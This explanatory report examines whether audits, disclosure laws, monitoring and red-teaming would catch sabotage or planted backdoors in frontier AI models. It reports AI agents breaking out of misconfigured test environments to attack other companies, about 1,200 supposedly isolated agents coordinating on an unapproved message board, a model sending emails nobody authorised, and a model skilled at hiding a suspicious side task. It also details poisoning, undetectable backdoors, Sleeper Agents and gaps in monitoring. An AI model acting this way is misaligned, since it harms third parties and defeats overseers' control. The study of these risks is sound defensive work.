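### Five levels of protection for weights

Security researchers have studied the theft of model weights much more than tampering. The standard reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 ways to attack weights and proposes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

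| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million and ten people for months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million and a hundred people for a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion and a thousand people for years |

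In 2024 the RAND researchers thought level 5 was out of reach for any company and would probably take years and government help.

Providers describe their protection more loosely. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it hopes and expects its models to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It names no RAND level and says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its 2025 policy was more explicit that its third level of safeguards did not cover attacks by state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance by recruiting an insider, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. The excluded attackers include the states that Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely saboteurs.

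In 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework used the RAND scale to recommend security levels for the whole industry. It recommended higher levels for more dangerous models, up to level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research, but Google did not claim to have reached level 4. OpenAI describes its security requirements in its own terms and sets stricter ones for models it rates High or Critical.

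RAND's highest security level involves keeping model weights on a completely isolated network. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical security.

### Why stopping thieves doesn't stop saboteurs

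To steal a model, a thief has to copy out a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the provider limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabyte per second, the theft takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

A saboteur only has to get a small amount of data in. If each of the 250 poisoned documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite held 10,000 characters, they would total about 2.5 megabytes, which the same connection could carry in a few seconds. An attacker who poisons public web pages doesn't need a connection, because the provider collects the pages itself. Limiting outgoing traffic is probably the best single defence against theft, but it doesn't stop either of these attacks.

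Theft and sabotage also require different access. A thief has to read the weights, while a saboteur has to change something that affects them, such as the training data, the training code or the scoring of the model's answers. People can change any of these without access to the weights file.

A saboteur's change has to survive the rest of training and the provider's tests, whereas a thief is finished once the copy arrives. In an essay on his Substack, Banerjee argues that crude changes to the weights are easy to spot, because developers save the model at regular intervals and record how well it predicts text. Adding random noise to the weights, for example, causes a sudden jump in errors. He adds that he wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped this check.

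Poisoned data causes no such jump. If a developer could guarantee that nobody had altered its stored training data, Banerjee suggests, it could run the whole set through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. One of the documents would contain the trigger and might set off that behaviour. This would be expensive, and the developer might have to know what misbehaviour to look for. The test might also miss triggers that a model infers from individually harmless examples.

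He also writes that nobody has produced a framework for integrity comparable to RAND's framework for theft. An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST, the US government's standards institute, to write voluntary ones, and they doubt that companies will invest enough without government involvement.

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 an attacker used deceptive text messages to breach Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The attacker took names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business users. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained requests, answers, passwords or access keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Mixpanel had advertised a SOC 2 Type II report, and OpenAI had one too. The breach doesn't prove that either report was wrong, because an auditor can confirm that staff receive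 training about deceptive messages but not that nobody will fall for one.

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 gave more reason to doubt security certificates. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its certifications through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. An anonymous critic had just accused Delve of inventing evidence and using auditors who approved everything. Delve denied the accusations.

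One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write and grade training material for AI developers. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor afterwards. Public reports concerned stolen data, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's training examples may also be able to change them, and the supplier's auditors would not be looking for such changes.

The clearest public case of tampering by someone inside a provider happened at xAI. In May 2025 its Grok chatbot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because it happened in so many conversations. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. Unlike the model's weights, these instructions are text that anybody can read and correct. xAI promised stricter review, published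 the instructions and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

Some controls fail without any attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in August. It had received its ISO 42001 certificate four months before the lapse began and held it throughout, but the standard does not require auditors to check whether a particular filter is running for a particular group of users.

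### Anthropic's changes after its models broke into other companies

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response to the July incidents. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to them, because the models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment that another organisation ran. A provider's own audit would not normally cover such an environment.

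Most of the security work described in the post started in April, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet fixed criteria before returning to their previous work.

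After the incidents, Anthropic added a program that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape, the program blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models without the usual cybersecurity filters must now seal the test environment, check the seal before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live.

Blocking outgoing traffic mainly hinders thieves, but using fewer accounts and verifying services would also hinder saboteurs. The change most relevant to sabotage involves training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It let the flagged ones back only after repair, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review.

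Anthropic was looking for accidental faults. It admits that some still get through and that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms. A planted fault could get through in the same way, particularly if a colleague of the reviewer planted it.

Customers mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of these improvements, although it plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, concludes that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

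### Illinois, California and the White House accord

Three new schemes would introduce AI safety audits. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, and the White House accord followed on 29 September.

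| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | What customers will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the act and its own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whatever the developer chooses to share |
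| White House accord | The developer | Whether its controls and monitoring work | No promised report |

The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An outside auditor will therefore have to consider both tampering and theft, whether by employees or hackers. The act doesn't define "unreleased model weights", though the phrase probably includes the weights of a model that customers can use but not download.

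That clause of the act does not mention tampering with training data. The developer also writes the framework, much as it writes its own controls for a SOC 2 audit, so it could receive a clean report by following a modest plan. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read it on its premises and restrict their notes.

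Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It may well redact the passages about protecting weights, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes at the annualised revenue that Reuters' source reported for July. The act gives customers no right to sue.

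California's SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit, and the Office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, describes its framework as voluntary. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

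Under AB 1405, California will open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, where people can report misconduct, and will bar unregistered firms from audits that the law covers, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that she expected more rules to follow.

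SB 813 could affect a sabotage case even though it is voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The provider would show the court its clean audit, and the customer would have to explain that the auditor had never looked for tampering.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that signed the White House accord will build four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from that team and the outside reviewer. Microsoft did not sign the accord, and the companies that did agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and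 no single method of testing. Directors who receive a bad report can order repairs without telling customers. The committee's independence from management would matter a great deal if an executive ordered the sabotage.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

All three schemes let the developer choose its auditor. Illinois bans any financial interest between the two firms and fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that reports problems can still lose the next year's contract.

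Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how auditors' incentives affect their reports in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the usual system kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit, though it was often well above it. Auditors in the test group reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

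The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Inspectors could also repeat a measurement at the same chimney, and there is no equally simple check for a poisoned model. Even so, the study is a good reason for legislators not to let developers choose their own auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and it could pay auditors from the same fees.

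## What must providers publish, and what do the reports say about sabotage?

Providers share SOC 2 reports only with customers who sign for them, but they also publish a great deal that anyone can read. The fictional company's security team could download all of it before the company signs the contract. Most of what the team would find about sabotage concerns models that might misbehave on their own, and very little concerns people who tamper with models.

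### System cards, frameworks, risk reports and incident reports

Providers normally issue a system card with each major model. The card describes the tests they ran, the dangerous abilities they looked for and the safeguards they added. Some cards arrive late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but published its card about six weeks later.

A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have written their own.

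Anthropic also began publishing risk reports under the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. A system card covers one release, whereas the February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses all the company's models, including those only its staff use, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

Incident reports come closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the company has to explain a particular event that went wrong. But the company usually decides how far to investigate and when to publish.

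### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, its main duties fall on developers above about the same revenue and computing thresholds as those in the Illinois audit law. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a public report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The Legislature exempted those summaries and the companies' incident reports from public-records requests.

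Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Customers can't sue under the act, but the office must also accept incident reports from the public, so the fictional company could send one.

SB 53 protects employees who warn a regulator or their employer about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on the data team who noticed a colleague's odd uploads might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

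New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote much of it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Davis Polk, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and that office can write further rules. The original bill barred developers from firing staff who flagged risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act appears to leave that protection to the state's general labour law.

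The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. Most large providers meet them by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still binds it. Developers who follow the Code send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a safety report on each model. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

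Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, a thousand times what the fictional company pays for its agent in a year.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |
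| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | General labour law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Can a customer enforce it? | No | No | No, but some can complain |

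The last entry refers to firms that build a model into their own AI systems. They have a right to documentation about the model and can file a complaint with the Commission, which decides what to do. A firm that sells a coding product based on another company's model would qualify. The fictional company probably would not, because it only uses the agent to write ordinary software.

### Would a provider have to report sabotage?

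Suppose the provider discovers that an employee has tampered with the coding agent. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fictional company's $20 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. New York borrowed California's main definitions.

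A report to the EU is more likely. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and an intruder's tampering could well count as one. But the report would go to officials, who don't have to pass it on to customers.

The three sets of rules deal with prevention a little better. California and Illinois require, in the same words, that frameworks describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The Code goes further by asking signatories to check training data for signs of tampering, though developers can keep the details of those checks from the public.

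Federal law may also override state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of the state law. He also objects that Anthropic complied with the law by writing a separate, weaker framework that does not bind its internal use of models at all. Anthropic states in its February report that it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Its most informative publications are therefore largely voluntary, and the state can't fine it for writing less next year. Dario Amodei answered Calvin at length and cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its long reports as evidence of good faith.

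### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run for later reports. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as Anthropic was using them that summer. They judged that there was a very low, though "not fully negligible", risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues on a separate internal team reviewed the argument, as did METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reports that it received drafts with and without the redactions and agreed with the overall conclusion.

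Anthropic (2025) said it cut passages that would have made misuse easier, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical staff and METR could read the full version, and Anthropic asked METR whether the cuts were appropriate.

Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for its future frontier models. On 11 February 2026 it published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes a four-part argument. The company then repeated much the same argument in its first full risk report.

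Anthropic first argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Earlier Claude models had been used heavily without warning signs, and Opus 4.6 resembled them. Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might teach a model to seek power. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 extensive information about every training environment and asked it to score each one from 0 to 100, where 100 meant very concerning. No environment scored above 18, but Opus 4.5 is one of the models that the argument assumes are trustworthy. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to build misaligned models on purpose, and found it hard to make one that consistently hid its aims.

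The second part is based on tests of Opus 4.6, including simulated situations meant to tempt it, partial inspections of its internal workings and monitoring of early use. Anthropic found no evidence of hidden goals, but it found the model too eager in some tasks. In rare cases, the model took actions nobody had authorised, such as sending emails.

Third, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to fool the tests, which would undermine this evidence. But it admits the worrying result that Opus 4.6, when instructed to, was much better than its predecessors at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work without attracting attention. Fourth, it argues that the model couldn't reason in secret or carry out long plans well enough to do serious damage while the company was monitoring it.

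Anthropic doesn't consider any single part sufficient, but concludes from all of them together that the risk is "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted report, including a revised version of 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it found the evidence clearly presented overall, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

### Why the argument does not cover planted sabotage

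Under Anthropic's definition, sabotage involves an AI model autonomously exploiting or tampering with an organisation's systems. The definition therefore covers poisoned training data only if a model did the poisoning, not an engineer. Two of the eight paths to disaster that Anthropic examines involve planted backdoors and poisoned data, and in both the saboteur is a model trying to help its successors.

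The four parts of the argument also fail to carry over to deliberate sabotage of training. Good experience with earlier models is no evidence about whether somebody has since poisoned the training data. Anthropic concedes this in the February report, writing of poisoning and other deliberate sabotage of training that "we cannot rule them out definitively". Tests that find no hidden goals don't help much either, because a backdoor can be a narrow habit with no goal behind it. Anthropic expects such backdoors to be "especially difficult to catch".

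Its third and fourth points assume that the model has to do the hiding and planning, but a model with a planted backdoor may not need to do either. If somebody has trained it to leave out a check whenever a certain company's name appears in the code, it can do so without deliberately deceiving anyone or planning beyond the next line, because the person who planted the backdoor did the planning months earlier.

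By its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had added a separate claim that "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". It is the last of eight claims about misalignment and takes up less than a page in a section of more than sixty. Anthropic's reasons are that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe.

The second reason is fair for catastrophes, which are all the report sets out to assess, but it should not reassure a customer. A foreign state has good reasons to want subtle bugs in another country's software, even though it has no reason to want the end of the world. Anthropic's assessment would not count as having failed if a backdoor cost the fictional company $20 million, or a thousand companies $20 million each, and led to nothing worse.

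### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August report describes the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication. It covers Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In a system card the following month, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

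The August report also revealed a gap in the February one, which did not treat contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk. The biological-weapons filters were still off for contractors' conversations when Anthropic wrote the February report. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that a software setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off both the filters and the record-keeping, so the traffic reached none of the company's monitoring systems. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, including 757 from the company's own teams, and Anthropic found no clear misuse. It accepted that the discovery made other undiscovered problems more likely.

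A setting that silently turns off record-keeping would be very useful to a dishonest employee. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited this one, but Anthropic's February assessment was limited by what its staff knew about their own systems.

Anthropic let Mythos 5 review the August report with access to internal documents. According to iXBT, the model's review described the report as mostly candid but found one section more reassuring than the full record justified, and it criticized Anthropic for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Publishing it was unusually open, but a model's opinion of its maker's honesty is weak evidence when somebody may have tampered with the model.

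Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and three days later corrected its account of how it had tested its monitoring of training. Testers had attacked one important component, not the whole monitoring system.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members, can order an outside review of a risk report. It had not ordered one for the August report when the blogger thezvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, under terms that changed during the autumn.

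| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted draft and other material | Redacted its own report | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact anything, but removed nothing | Questioned the method, agreed that the risk was low |
| Automated research section, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

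Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, relatively lightweight. They had no way to check the risk report against Anthropic's own records.

METR had far more access for the November work, which concerned how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a longer companion assessment, METR was free to tell readers whether Anthropic had cut anything that mattered, and used that freedom. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

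Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It depends much less on a provider than a paid auditor does, but it still needs the provider's invitation. Nobody had asked it to find out whether a person had altered a model.

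Anthropic now also has to describe its risks to investors. In its 26 October filing, made before selling shares to the public, it admitted that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and could miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of. Customers may find the bluntest admissions there, but with little detail about how likely each risk is.

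### OpenAI and Google on the same question

OpenAI and Google address sabotage by models in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It lists "undermining safeguards" separately as a research topic, without a threshold, and gives the example of a model that plants weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its rules.

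Google's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had a section on deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine human control, and Google extended that section in September. Two months later, Google reported testing whether Gemini 3 Pro could act stealthily and recognise its own situation, because a model that can do neither would struggle to work against its overseers. Google called this part of its assessment exploratory.

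The human threats in both frameworks are mainly theft of the weights and misuse by users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains why the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. That rating measures what the model could do to other people's computers, and it would be the same if somebody had planted a backdoor in the model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. METR states that, except where noted, none of the four companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. The study shows that competitors will accept a common outside assessment, and the same arrangement could also cover tampering by people.

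### How the 2026 incidents came out

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

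OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders publish alongside it. But METR called its investigation brief, and the outside researchers must have relied heavily on OpenAI's records. They were also investigating an obvious break-in, whereas someone investigating a sabotaged model would have to start without a victim who knew what had happened.

Anthropic's incidents show why a second search is worthwhile. On 30 July the company disclosed three break-ins, which it had found by having a model search about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, weeks before the company reported finding no dangerous goals in that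 model. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The February report doesn't account for the January break-in because nobody had noticed it yet. The break-in doesn't refute the report, though, since Anthropic believes the model was pursuing the task it had been given.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. A provider's early account can be wrong even if it is sincere. Calvin's list of criticisms quotes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked this back, and by 31 August it was also blaming two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

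OpenAI was slower to report an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been much tighter, if the act covered this kind of incident at all. Lawsuits over the July events have since begun, but neither lawsuits nor deadlines help until the company knows about an incident.

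### What the transparency scores measure

Customers without time to read all this can look up a score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run. It rates companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the questions were harder, so companies had not necessarily become more secretive. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and it is also where an outsider can most easily plant something harmful.

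The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. The experts base their grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

Both scores depend on what a company writes. A provider with excellent secret controls would do badly on the first index, and a provider whose staff ignored its controls would do well if it had published a detailed description of them. Neither set of researchers can inspect a training run, so sabotage would lower a company's score only after becoming public.

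### How much can a provider safely publish?

A provider has good reasons not to publish everything about its defences against tampering. If it listed the patterns its data filters search for, an attacker could write poisoned documents that avoided them. If it named the unmonitored parts of its network, intruders could target them.

This reasoning for secrecy is strongest when the saboteur is an outsider. Hiding the filters from customers does little to stop an employee on the data team, who can already read them. An executive who ordered the sabotage might also decide what to redact. Secrecy therefore protects least against the people best placed to tamper, and in those cases it leaves the customer worse off.

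Some facts would help customers without helping attackers much. A provider could publish how many people can change training data without a second person's approval, whether it searched the data for tampering before release, and whether an outsider repeated the search. It could also promise to tell customers within a fixed time if it found that someone had altered a model they had used. A court could test statements this specific, as a judge did in comparing SolarWinds' public description of its access controls with its staff's internal messages.

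For material that stays secret, the best compromise available is probably a reviewer who reads it and tells the public whether the redactions matter. SB 53 would make such a review easier to repeat, because a developer that redacts its published documents must keep the full text for five years. The review's value still depends on what the reviewer is asked and on whether any test could reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

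## Would testing find sabotage hidden in a model?

Providers test every leading model before they release it. The testing most likely to uncover sabotage is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Testers might ask for weapon recipes in roundabout ways, or give a coding agent an easy chance to cheat. The provider's own staff do most of this work, and hired specialists, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR do some of it.

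What testers can find depends on how much access and time the provider gives them. With black-box access they can send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. With white-box access they also have the weights, so they can watch the model's internal calculations and train it further. A few teams have also been able to search the training data. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. A clean result means that the testers noticed nothing wrong, given the access and time they had.

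### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

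| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures a day in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The rule holds only if the tests resemble the requests that customers actually send, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include. Suppose the trigger is the fictional company's name. A provider that answers a billion requests a day might receive 100 that contain it. If the provider drew its 10,000 tests at random from real traffic, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of them contained the name. Tests that a team wrote itself would almost certainly leave it out, so even a million clean results would not show how the model treats this customer.

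Testers also have to tell sabotage from ordinary errors. In the earlier example, a clean model left out the security check on 2% of pages and a sabotaged one on 3%. To have an 80% chance of telling those rates apart, testers would need to inspect about 3,800 pages from each model. They would also need to know that the model they were comparing against was clean.

Red teams pick the requests they think are most likely to cause trouble, and they find far more faults this way than they would by random sampling. But the 3/n bound no longer applies, because their requests are not a random sample. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they guessed where to look.

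### A backdoor that no questioner could find

Better guesses might not be enough to find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. They studied classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as sorting loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse.

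"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves that an attacker can take any classifier and build a second version that seems to behave identically. Anyone with a secret key can slightly alter an input to get the answer they want from the second version. The altered input carries a hidden digital signature, similar to those computers use to check who sent a file. The second version recognises the signature, and nobody can forge it without the key. If digital signatures are secure, a tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way of finding even one on which the two versions differ.

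The second theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data. For one training method, random Fourier features, an attacker can tamper with the random numbers that training starts from and leave no detectable sign in the finished model. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, on which much recent cryptography relies, are as hard as mathematicians believe.

Neither theorem transfers directly to a commercial language model. In the first, the attacker adds signature-checking machinery to the classifier, and someone with the weights might notice it. Nothing in the proof suggests that an attacker could add it by poisoning training data. The second covers simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, whereas developers adjust every layer of a language model. The first theorem still rules out a black-box test that is certain to catch every backdoor in every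 model, so a provider can't promise one.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In 2024 Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that, for some simple kinds of function, a defender can clean a suspect model without finding out whether it was sabotaged.

### Backdoors that researchers planted

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it, sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their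 trigger more precisely and misbehaved less during tests.

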